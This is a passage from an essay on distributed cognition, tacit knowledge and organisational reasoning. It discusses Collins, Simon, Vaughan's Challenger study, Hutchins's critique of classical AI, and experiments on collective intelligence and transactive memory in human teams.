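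In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into what people haven't told each other, bodily skill, and what a person picks up only by living in a society. The lead and the grease are mostly examples of the first kind. An AI system trained on the published papers would have started in the same position as the unsuccessful British builders, but one that could watch a working laboratory, or run many trials of its own, might have found the answer. Collins allows that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and two European laboratories were within six months of the Canadians on the more advanced design. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the limits of documents than for the dependence claim.

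The laser also made it easy to tell who had the know-how, because it either worked or didn't. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch (2013) sees a tension between the realism behind Collins's idea of tacit knowledge and the constructivism in his other work. In new areas of science, researchers dispute what a correct result would be, so they can't as easily use the result to decide who has the skill.

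### How procedures make up for limited reasoning

In 1935 Herbert Simon, then a political science student, studied how the city of Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board supervised the children and the public works department maintained the grounds, and they disagreed about how to divide the money. Simon had learned in economics that they should compare the benefit of the last dollar spent on supervision with that of the last dollar spent on maintenance. Nobody could measure those benefits, and the officials didn't try. They judged by the purposes of their own departments.

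Simon argued in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that a perfectly rational choice would require someone to list every option, foresee the consequences of each and compare them all, which nobody can do for any large decision. People instead reason from premises they take as given, and an organisation can supply these. Job descriptions set out which problems an official should deal with, rules exclude most of the options, and reports provide facts the official has no time to check. Each person then faces a problem small enough to solve, and the solutions have some chance of fitting together.

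Simon's example is the design of a British battleship. The naval staff specify the speed, guns and armour they want. Naval architects produce rough designs that show how much weight and expense each demand would add, and the staff revise their demands. Specialists in engines, gunnery and other fields work on their own parts. No one person designs the ship, because it requires more expertise than any individual has.

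A puzzle from Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) shows how large the saving can be. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who has to get all ten right at once faces 100<sup>10</sup> combinations and on average will try half of them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100^{10} = 5 \times 10^{19}$$

In Simon's example, a burglar faces a safe with ten dials. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can solve them one at a time, at about 50 tries each, or 500 in total. Dividing up work saves effort this way only when people can tell whether a part is right before the whole is finished. A machine with limited computing power would benefit too, so Simon's argument is a reason for an AI system to use something like procedures internally, but it doesn't show that people would have to carry them out.

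Procedures also lose information. James March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958), call one such loss uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person can't easily question it, so they have to trust it or start again. No large organisation could function if everyone re-examined everything, but a weak conclusion can look more certain each time it passes to another office.

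### Why following the rules isn't enough on a flight deck

Observers have found that formal rules don't explain the safety record of aircraft carriers. Aircraft take off and land in a small moving space, among fuel, weapons and a young crew whose members leave after a few years. Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley spent long periods aboard in the 1980s. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they describe a formal hierarchy that loosens when operations become intense, so that the people who know most about a problem take charge of it, whatever their rank. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop flight operations, and must do so if they see a danger.

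In *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993), Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts suggest that safety on aircraft carrier flight decks comes from how crew members connect their actions. Each member acts as a contributor to a joint operation, keeps track of what the others are doing, and adjusts to fit. They call this heedful interrelating. On their account, a crew that followed procedures out of habit would have more accidents than one that followed the same procedures heedfully. If they are right, the procedures an AI system could copy from manuals would matter less to safety than the way crew members interrelate.

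Heed is hard to observe separately from its results. Weick and Roberts illustrate their concept with episodes from the deck, but they don't score crews for heed and then count the accidents. If an observer calls a crew heedful because nothing went wrong, the explanation is circular. Carriers also have enormous budgets and train constantly, which might account for much of their safety record.

### How NASA's routines carried an error forward

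On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, letting hot gas escape. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues from NASA's archives and from interviews that managers largely followed the safety rules, contrary to a common explanation that they broke them under pressure to keep to a schedule.

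Engineers first found an eroded O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no erosion. They investigated, concluded from tests and calculations that the seal would hold with considerably more damage, and classed the risk as acceptable. The next flights seemed to confirm this. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it and extended the range of what they accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Like Dunbar's biologists, the engineers built theories to explain their surprises instead of ignoring them, but these theories led them to think they understood a dangerous joint well.

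The conclusion then went up through a series of reviews, and each level saw a shorter summary than the one below, an example of uncertainty absorption on a large scale. The reviews provided little independent checking because they all relied on the same engineering analysis, much as every speed in Hutchins's cockpit depended on one reading of the aircraft's weight.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, heard that the weather would be unusually cold. They advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when gas had got past an O-ring. NASA managers objected that the same thing had happened on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had examined the soot from both flights and thought the cold one had come much closer to disaster. But he couldn't quantify this,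 and NASA's reviews required numbers. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

Some of the missing evidence was already in the files. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the earlier flights, including those without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. Nobody presented that comparison during the discussion. The organisation did have access to Boisjoly's judgement, which was close to tacit knowledge, but it had no accepted way of giving that judgement weight against a chart. On a flight deck, a sailor with a similar worry could have stopped the operation before explaining why.

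Vaughan was writing after the Challenger disaster, and hindsight makes it easier to pick out the warnings that mattered. NASA had also followed the same routines before 24 flights that returned safely. Even so, her case study shows that roles, records and reviews do not reliably make an organisation wiser than its members. An AI system that faithfully reproduced NASA's review process would have reproduced this weakness too.

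### Selection and boundaries

Most of these organisations were unusually good at what they did. Dunbar looked for world-famous scientists, Latour's host Roger Guillemin shared a Nobel prize in 1977, and Roberts chose carriers because they rarely failed. None of these studies followed a mediocre laboratory to see whether it held the same sort of meetings but got worse results. Collins found a British group that had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser but gave up when it couldn't get the laser to run. He left the group out of his sample because it had entered the field too recently.

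The cases show that successful groups use knowledge their documents omit, and that members may not know they are using it. This should also apply to AI companies, since they are laboratories too. It is harder to say how much of that knowledge a machine could do without, because no observer has listed all of it or measured what happens when it is missing.

The answer also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Collins notes that whether a set of scientists counts as a group is partly a matter of definition. The system looks poor at sharing knowledge if it includes all seven British laboratories, since eight of the 21 possible pairs hadn't heard of each other's work on the laser. The same events look like a successful apprenticeship if the system is just one laboratory and the one that taught it. Vaughan includes the budget pressures on NASA as well as the engineers, and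 so places part of the cause of the accident outside the meeting where people made the decision.

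## The argument that classical AI mistook a social system for a mind

Classical AI, which dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s, explained intelligence as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. In the last chapter of *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins argues that its founders attributed to the individual mind abilities that people have only in combination with tools and other people. He later called this a "fundamental category error" in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*. If he is right, a classical computer program resembles an office more than a clerk, which affects what such a program could replace.

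### How the argument runs

1. People do much of their hardest reasoning by writing symbols down and changing them according to rules they have learned.
2. Alan Turing modelled his abstract computing machine on a person doing this with pencil and paper.
3. The person, the paper and the rules can do more together than the person can do alone.
4. The founders of classical AI treated Turing's machine as a model of the mind, and so credited the person's head with the abilities of the whole arrangement.
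5. A classical symbol system is therefore a model of a social and material practice with the person taken out.

Turing's paper *On Computable Numbers* (1936) supports the claim that he modelled his machine on a person calculating on paper. It describes a computer, which then meant a person who did calculations for a living, working on squared paper like that in a child's arithmetic book. The person looks at a few symbols at a time, and what they do next depends on those symbols and their "state of mind". Turing replaced the paper with a tape divided into squares, and the states of mind with a finite list of machine states.

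Long multiplication shows how much the arrangement adds. To work out 47 × 36 on paper, a person only has to multiply single digits, write the results in the right columns and add them up. The paper holds the 282 and the 1,410 until the person adds them to get 1,692, and other people worked out the method centuries ago. Most people find the same calculation much harder without paper. An observer who saw only the question and the answer might credit the person with a much better memory than they have.

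In UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, a short guide for students, Hutchins describes the mistake as assuming that socio-cultural systems and the people in them have identical cognitive properties. He says this assumption is how symbols in the head came to be seen as the basic machinery of thought. On his account, the classical picture also left the hands and eyes little to do except supply input at the start of a long process and deliver output at the end.

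Reviewers disagreed about what this meant for the idea that the mind is a computer. Inman Harvey, a robotics researcher writing in Times Higher Education, welcomed Hutchins as another person who had abandoned the idea. Button complained in *Book Review* that Hutchins had kept the computer model and extended it to social life, where it would be just as wrong. Each reviewer describes part of Hutchins's position. He says that the team computes, but he leaves open what happens inside each sailor.

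The weakest part of the argument is the move from history to psychology, because where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is true. People compared the heart to a pump, which is an artifact, and the heart really is a pump. The brain might likewise manipulate symbols even though Turing took the idea from someone writing on paper. Hutchins's history removes one reason to believe this, but he needs evidence about brains to refute it.

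### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave classical AI its best-known statement in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). Simon had studied how organisations divide up decisions before he turned to computers. The paper defines a physical symbol system as a set of physical patterns, called symbols, that can be combined into expressions, together with processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the system can carry out.

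Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If such a system is sufficient, engineers could in principle make a generally intelligent machine by building a large enough symbol system and organising it properly. If it is necessary, anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Hutchins's argument applies to the claim of necessity, which is the one about people. Even if he is right about human minds, symbol systems could still be sufficient for intelligence.

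Newell and Simon knew they were making an assumption. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, quotes Newell as calling it a hypothesis that the symbols in his theory include the ones people use every day. They also had evidence, having asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles and written programs that went through similar steps. Hutchins could answer that people solve such puzzles with methods they learned from others, so their reports would follow those methods whatever the brain was doing.

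An episode from the beginning of AI fits Hutchins's account well. Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw designed the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in formal logic. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991), Simon recalls trying it out in January 1956, before it ran on a computer. He gave instruction cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students, so that each acted as one part of the program. The group proved theorems, although the youngest child was nine. The ability to prove them belonged to the people and cards together. But a computer was soon running the program and finding the proofs without those people.

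### The Chinese room as a system

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980 as an attack on classical AI. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book and follows its rules to pass out other shapes, which turn out to be good answers. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he holds that computation concerns only the form of symbols, whereas thoughts have meaning.

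Hutchins instead treats the room, with its man, baskets and rules, as a small socio-cultural system. The room can answer questions in Chinese but the man can't, so the system's abilities differ from the man's. Similarly, a navigation team can work out a ship's position even though the sailor who reports a three-digit bearing has no idea where the ship is.

Searle had already considered a similar response, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls the systems reply. It holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

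This is a serious objection to the claim that the system understands. It is a weaker objection to Hutchins, whose argument requires only that the system have abilities the man lacked. A man who memorised the rule book would gain those abilities by internalising an arrangement that other people had designed, much as skilled abacus users learn to calculate on an imagined abacus. This is a small version of the replication claim. Whether an AI system that had absorbed the workings of a tax office would understand taxation is a separate question from whether it would calculate the right tax.

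In *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the literary scholar Katherine Hayles goes further than Hutchins. She says the room can be said to "know" Chinese, at least in its behaviour, and she counts the rule book, the baskets and even the door slot as "cognizers". This stretches "cognizer" too far to be useful. If a slot qualifies because it lets some things through, most objects do too, and the label doesn't help explain why this room can answer questions when an ordinary one can't.

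### Whether team members could still be symbol-processors

Alonso Vera and Simon defended symbolic models in 1993, two years before Hutchins's book came out. Other researchers had argued that people often act by responding directly to their surroundings, with little use of an internal plan. Vera and Simon replied that the robots and programs these critics admired also contained symbols, because they defined a symbol as an internal pattern that stands for something outside. Clancey objected that structures in the brain need not be the same kind of thing as the symbols people write down. The broad definition makes the symbolic view hard to refute but less informative, since nearly all theories of the brain include internal states that stand for things.

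The statistician Shalizi raises a similar objection to Hutchins in *Naval Collective Intelligence*. He thinks nothing in the fieldwork conflicts with the classical view, because a team may simply be a special environment for individuals who process symbols. A slide rule helps because people find it easier to line up marks than to work out a sine, which is a fact about individual minds. Shalizi can imagine Simon using Hutchins's observations to illustrate his own theory. Simon had argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that an ant's winding path across a beach mostly reflects the shape of the beach, and that people's behavior may likewise mostly reflect their environment. The classical view therefore gave the environment a larger role than Hutchins's history suggests.

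Hutchins's best reply is that behaviour can look symbolic without any internal symbols. Hutchins (2008), in *The role of cultural practices in the emergence of modern human intelligence*, discusses an experiment by Thompson and colleagues on five chimpanzees. The animals had to match relations between objects. An animal that saw two identical cups, for example, would have to choose a pair of identical shoes over a shoe and a ball. Infant chimpanzees fail at this even after extensive training. Thompson and colleagues reported that chimpanzees could succeed without language training if they had learned to use one token for "same" and another for "different". They inferred that the animals were matching imagined tokens. Hutchins thinks the animals more likely relied on non-symbolic representations. He was reinterpreting a small experiment, and he didn't test his explanation against theirs. Still,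 if both explanations fit the result, nobody can tell from the behaviour alone what mechanism produced it.

Shalizi also objects that Hutchins has no theory of how people think together. Hutchins later conceded much of this, writing that *Cognition in the Wild* gives a "profoundly incomplete" account of how cognitive properties arise from people's interaction with the world and says almost nothing about the navigators' bodies. His later work on the videos supplies some of what was missing. Before choosing landmarks, navigators picture the lines of position on the chart, trace them with a finger in the air or on the paper, or lay the plotting tool roughly in place. They draw a pencil line only when they have a real bearing. Hutchins takes these movements to be the reasoning itself. A classical theorist could say that the reasoning happens in the brain and the finger helps the navigator keep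 track, and the videos don't settle which view is right.

### Whether the group itself thinks

Philosophers have mostly argued about the further claim that a crew and its equipment make up something that thinks. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a tool can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. They mock the opposite view with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The philosopher Blomberg explains in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that they would call the work on Hutchins's ship "naturally occurring computation". They reserve "cognition" for a kind of process that, as far as anyone knows, happens only in brains.

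One of Hutchins's own examples shows why their objection is hard to dismiss. In 1976 he interviewed Dauya, who set the farming calendar for villages in the Trobriand Islands. The weather there varies too much from year to year to be a reliable guide, so Dauya watched for the Pleiades, a cluster of stars that becomes visible just before dawn in early June. Hutchins says the ability to fix the calendar belongs to a system that includes Dauya's brain and body, the sky and the practices he had learned. Dauya needed the stars, but that may not make them part of his thinking, since a reader also needs light and nobody considers the lamp part of the reader's understanding.

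The objection doesn't refute Hutchins's criticism of classical AI. He accuses classical AI of confusing the computation that goes on around people with the thinking in their heads, and Adams and Aizawa also separate the two.

In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, Hutchins (2013) instead says that no experiment could prove or disprove distributed cognition, because it is a way of choosing what to look at and makes no empirical claims. This protects the approach from Adams and Aizawa's objections, but it weakens the critique of classical AI. That critique makes an empirical claim about what people's heads contain, and adopting a perspective can't show that the claim is true.

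Robert Rupert's more modest view is that thinking stays in the head but depends heavily on things outside it. Blomberg illustrates this with a study of a control room on the London Underground. The two people on duty constantly watched each other out of the corner of their eye and acted in ways that let each see what the other was doing. Psychologists could investigate what makes this possible without treating the control room as a thinker. Rupert also argues that a group mind would need mental representations of its own. A crew's charts and spoken numbers don't qualify under the main theories of what makes a representation mental. Still, Rupert and Hutchins would both expect a navigator to do much worse without charts and colleagues. They would also expect a machine that replaced only the navigator to need some substitute for them.

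Blomberg himself thinks the approach depends on an assumption that its supporters rarely defend. Hutchins draws a system's boundary where little information crosses it. But the sailors who take bearings are connected to the plotting table by a telephone line that carries only a few digits at a time, so by this test the boundary should run through the middle of the team. Hutchins (2013) later suggested that intelligent systems at every scale consist of dense clusters with sparser links between them. A sparse link within the team would then be expected, but the test would pick out several nested systems and give no reason to choose the team over the others.

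Blomberg concludes that the team counts as a subject for cognitive science only if it is some kind of agent. Hutchins writes as though it were one, describing the team as perceiving, remembering, noticing its own errors and even showing confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Blomberg doesn't decide whether groups can be agents, but he tentatively suggests that a group might qualify if it processed representations that none of its members had as their own.

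The ship doesn't seem to meet this condition. Shalizi could find nothing in Hutchins's book that looked like a representation belonging to the team alone, since the quartermaster can read the chart. He contrasts this with a brain, where nobody can assign an idea to a particular neuron. A market might be a better candidate. Shalizi credits the economist Friedrich Hayek with noticing that markets perform calculations that no trader could. For example, a price can reflect a shortage that most buyers have never heard of.

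Giere's compromise avoids most of this trouble. He would let cognitive scientists use "cognition" as a technical term for whatever a system does to produce knowledge, but keep everyday words such as "believe" and "remember" for persons. The crew and its instruments then form a cognitive system because they repeatedly produce the ship's position, but only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know it. Blomberg notes that critics may find the new definition redundant, because social scientists already have ways of studying organisations.

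On Giere's view, a satellite receiver on an empty bridge produces a position that nobody knows. This would not make the ship any worse at avoiding rocks. Attributing agency only to people may help to decide who is responsible for a collision, but it doesn't limit what a machine in the plotter's place could do.

### Whether the critique reaches neural networks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which don't start from explicit symbols or rules that someone has written for them. A network consists of many simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them to improve its outputs. The original critique therefore doesn't apply to the way engineers build these systems.

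Hutchins was sympathetic to this kind of AI from early on and used networks to represent individual people in his simulations of communication. In the 1990s, he and a colleague also built computer models of how a community could develop a shared vocabulary with no teacher. The problem resembled that of how separate visual modules in a brain could learn to exchange information about depth, which the network researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Suzanna Becker had studied. Both solutions had the same mathematical form and gradually increased mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another. Hutchins (2013) describes the brain itself as a huge distributed system in which thinking emerges from interactions among neurons.

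Neural network researchers made an argument similar to Hutchins's. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues, Hinton among them, proposed that people do long multiplication by recognising one simple pattern at a time and writing down the result, and that they can later learn to imagine the paper. Hutchins likewise wrote, in a line Latour quotes in Keller and Bazerman's symposium, that symbols seem to be "in the world first and only later in the head". A language model's symbols also come from the world, because it learns from text that people wrote. When it writes out its working before answering, that text serves the same purpose as the paper.

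People can still make this mistake when they interpret a network's results. Hutchins warns that experimenters may credit a participant with an outcome that the experiment's set-up helped to produce. If a language model solves a problem with a calculator, a search engine and instructions that an expert spent a week refining, the model, the tools and the expert solved it together. The model may do much worse on its own. But it would be just as wrong to conclude that the tools or the expert must always remain outside the machine.

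### What computers have already taken over

Hutchins's conclusion also helps the case for automation. If a symbol system models a social practice with the person taken out, engineers who build one can run part of that practice without the person. Latour reads the last chapter similarly, as claiming that computers may be good descriptions of socio-cultural systems but not of minds. Clerks once worked out wages, sorted cards and updated ledgers by hand, and computers now do most of this. By Hutchins's argument, the clerks' competence was partly in the forms, files and rules, and he gives no reason why a machine couldn't use them.

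Shalizi treats standard forms, punch cards, adding machines and computers as successive improvements in administration. In 1998, after decades of office computing, he cited estimates that over 40% of the American workforce still handled data. So machines could take over many clerical steps without eliminating the need for office workers.

People coordinate the steps of a task as well as carrying them out. In a passage that Latour quotes, Hutchins calls them a "malleable and adaptable coordinating tissue" whose job is to see that the right things happen. A payroll program can calculate overtime correctly and still keep paying an employee who died last month, until a clerk notices. Programmers could automate the steps they knew how to specify, but this kind of noticing was hard to specify. This limited classical programs, but Hutchins doesn't show that it limits every machine.

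He raises one possible obstacle to the replication claim. A society has a different architecture from an individual mind and passes information around differently, so some things groups do may be impossible for any individual to internalise. This is a point about human minds, though, and an AI system doesn't have to be built like one. Its designers could divide it into many parts that have different information and can exchange only some of it, as the members of a crew do.

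## Controlled experiments on human teams

Hutchins observed a navigation team but couldn't change who was on it. Experimenters can assign people to teams at random, give every team the same work and change one condition for some of the teams. If the results then differ by more than chance would explain, the condition caused the difference.

### Whether some groups are better at everything

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use factor analysis to summarise this pattern as a single number for each person, called general intelligence or *g*. The method starts from a table of correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. If all the correlations are positive, one hidden quantity might account for them.

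The same method works for groups. In the simplest model, the score of group $i$ on task $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j c_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ is the group's general ability, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything specific to that group on that task. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how much the task depends on general ability (it is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the growth model). If the scores are standardized and the model is right, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings, so the analyst looks for loadings that reproduce the table of correlations. A task's squared loading is the share of the variance in its scores that general ability accounts for. The average of these squares over all the tasks is the "variance explained".

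Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested 699 people in 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people finished with an architectural design problem. The first factor, which the researchers called *c* for collective intelligence, explained 43% of the variance in the groups' scores in one study and 44% in the other. The next factor explained 18% and 20%. In tests of individuals, the first factor typically explains 30–50%.

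The 43% sounds like more than it is. If $n$ tasks all correlate with each other to the same degree $r$, the first factor explains a share of

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

The first study had five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28, which means a single factor explains 42% of the variance. Five uncorrelated tasks would give 20%, and random variation between groups would raise that figure. Woolley and colleagues' cut-off for ruling out chance corresponds to about 28%. Their factor exceeds it, but the 42% mostly reflects the modest correlation between the tasks.

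Prediction is a better test. A group's *c* score correlated 0.52 with its result at checkers, whereas its members' average intelligence correlated only 0.18, which was indistinguishable from chance. When 63 people did the design problem alone, their intelligence scores predicted how well they did (a correlation of 0.33), but when groups did it, their members' average score didn't reliably predict the result.

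Woolley and colleagues then looked for features of a group that went with a high *c*:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 | 2% |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 | 4% |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 | 5% |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 | 7% |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 | 17% |

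Social sensitivity here means the score on a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is feeling. Women scored higher than men, which accounted for most of the effect of having more women in a group. Only some of the groups wore the electronic badges that recorded who spoke. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction didn't predict *c*.

These results are weak evidence that listening matters more than intelligence, though popular accounts often reduce them to that claim. With fewer than 200 groups, the gap between correlations of 0.26 and 0.15 could easily be chance. Random assignment also puts intelligence at a disadvantage in this comparison, because averaging the scores of three people drawn at random reduces their spread by about 42%, which tends to weaken any correlation. The experimenters also didn't assign anyone to take turns,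 so a group might have done badly because one person talked too much, or one person might have taken over because the others had nothing to offer.

The eye test is also a questionable measure of how well people read faces. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 study of pairs, notes that most people without a clinical condition score near the top, so the test may not separate them well. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that the test predicted collective intelligence as well in groups that communicated only by text as in groups that met face to face. Members of the text-only groups couldn't see each other's eyes, so the test must measure more than skill at reading faces.

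### Whether the factor is only the members' own ability

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor was weak. They objected, among other things, that the factor explains little of the variance in many of the tasks. Figures from the first study, in 2010, support this objection. The *c* score accounted for 74% of the differences between groups in matrix puzzles and 64% in typing, but only 18% in moral reasoning and 14% in brainstorming, so it would have been a poor guide to how well a group produced ideas.

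They also argued that groups that barely tried may have inflated the correlations. Suppose 36 groups have unrelated scores on two tasks, and four more groups make no effort and score two standard deviations lower on both. Across all 40 groups, the two tasks correlate at about 0.26, close to the average that Woolley and colleagues found. In the World Economic Forum article *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all affect how well a team performs, and that group dynamics are too complex for one general factor to predict.

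Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, agreed that the measures need improving, but replied that their critics had misread the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to the tasks, and that the data don't support the low-effort explanation. An employer would probably count reliable effort as part of what makes a team good, but it would be odd to call it intelligence.

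Bates and Gupta (2016) made a more damaging criticism in *Smart groups of smart people*. They ran three studies with 312 people and did find a general factor, but the members' individual IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did no better. If they are right, a group's collective intelligence (*c*) mostly reflects the general intelligence (*g*) of its individual members.

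It is hard to explain why two research teams got 80% and 2% from such similar experiments. Part of the gap is probably statistical, because Bates and Gupta modelled the underlying abilities with measurement error removed, while noise in either test weakens a plain correlation. Bates and Gupta's samples were also small, with 106 groups in total.

Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled the studies that had compared *c* with performance on a separate task. The average correlation was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. The average correlation between group members' average IQ and performance was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The apparent advantage of *c* is uncertain, because only five samples had measured IQ, and earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between IQ and group performance at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues calculate that around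 80% of the studies were too small to detect the effects being tested.

They also noticed that Woolley and her collaborators succeeded every time they tried to reproduce the factor, while independent researchers always failed at least in part. The original team may know details of the method that its papers leave out, as the builders of the TEA laser did, so this pattern doesn't imply misconduct. But a finding that only one network of researchers can reproduce is less secure than the number of published studies suggests.

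The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), comes from that network. It combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How the group worked together was the strongest predictor of its score, followed by the skill of its members and the make-up of the group. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), the process measures were about twice as important as individual skill. The data included groups of strangers and people who already worked together, online and face to face. Members' ability was a substantial predictor in this analysis, unlike in the 2010 results. The comparison favors process measures, because they describe the group at work, whereas individual skill is tested before the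 group starts.

Researchers still disagree about how many factors make up collective intelligence. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) found that a general factor with three factors beneath it, for collective memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the same 22 studies better than the alternatives they tried. The fit was best for established groups. *High-performing teams*, a study of 85 university students, instead favoured two factors, which resemble a standard division of individual intelligence into acquired knowledge and fluid reasoning.

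Groups therefore probably differ in some general ability, at least on short laboratory tasks, but the experiments haven't shown that this ability is largely separate from the ability of their members. Even if process is twice as important as skill, that ratio holds only for the range of people sampled. Students at one university differ far less in skill from each other than they do from ten-year-olds. In a sample that included both, skill would account for much more of the variance, even if groups worked in the same way. So we can't use the ratio to predict what would happen if every member of a team became far more capable than any human.

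### Knowing who knows what

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory in the mid-1980s, after thinking about couples. Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of which member knows what. It lets the group send new information to the right person and get it back later. In a couple, for example, one partner may keep track of the bills and the other of birthdays, and neither has to remember both as long as each knows whom to ask.

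*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) reports an experiment with 118 people who had been dating for at least three months. Some were paired with their own partners and others with strangers, and each pair was asked to remember items from various topics. Without further instructions, the real couples remembered more between them than the strangers did. But when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, presumably because the assignment conflicted with a division of labour they already had. So the couples' advantage didn't come simply from being comfortable together. Redesigning a working team without regard to how its members already divide the work could similarly make it perform worse.

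Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested the idea on a task that resembles factory work. They taught students to assemble a radio from a kit by fitting many small components into the right places on a circuit board. Some students trained in groups of three and others trained alone. A week later, those who had trained together worked in the same groups, and those who had trained alone were put into new groups of three. Each group wrote down what it could remember of the procedure, then built a radio without instructions.

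The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes in assembling the radio. Liang and colleagues also had observers rate videotapes of the groups for signs of transactive memory: whether members specialised in different parts of the job, coordinated smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge. These ratings accounted statistically for the benefit of group training, while ratings of motivation and group cohesion did not.

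People who have trained together also know each other better and have practised working in a group, either of which could also explain why they do better. Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1996), in *Socially Shared Cognition at Work*, added two conditions to test these explanations. In one, people trained alone and then did a team-building exercise with their future group, so that they got to know each other without learning who was good at radios. In the other, people trained in groups but were then reshuffled into new ones, so that they had practised group work, but not with their new colleagues. Neither arrangement helped much, and only the groups that had trained together and stayed together did well.

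In a further experiment, reported in *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people alone and then gave each group a written summary of how good its members were at different parts of the task. These groups did about as well as those that had trained together. Each of the three experiments rules out a rival explanation, so together they make a strong case that knowing who is good at what can itself improve the work. In this task at least, that knowledge could be written down, so it isn't tacit in any deep sense, and a machine could keep a record of it as easily as a person could.

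Keeping the list up to date is harder. In *Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance*, Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007) replaced some members of groups that had already learned to work together. The remaining members tended to keep their old division of labour even though it no longer suited the group's members, and performance suffered. It suffered less when the experimenters prompted them to think about what everyone now knew. Hutchins's crews faced the same problem whenever experienced sailors left. The Navy's fixed roles presumably helped, since a newcomer to the plotting table takes over a known set of duties.

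### Agreeing about how the task works

Transactive memory allows people to know different things. A shared mental model is team members' common understanding of the task and the team. If two pilots both expect the aircraft to slow down before the flaps go out, neither has to explain the next step. Such agreement should matter most when there is no time to talk.

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, studied 56 pairs of students who flew combat missions on a computer simulator. One student steered, while the other controlled the speed and weapons. To measure their mental models, the experimenters asked each student separately to rate how closely features of the task were related to each other, and to do the same for features of the team. The more closely the two students' ratings matched, the more the pair counted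 as sharing a model.

Pairs with similar mental models of the task or the team went on to coordinate better and fly better missions. Their better coordination fully accounted for the link between similar models and performance. But the experimenters measured, and did not control, how similar the models were, so pairs of quick learners might have ended up with both similar models and better results.

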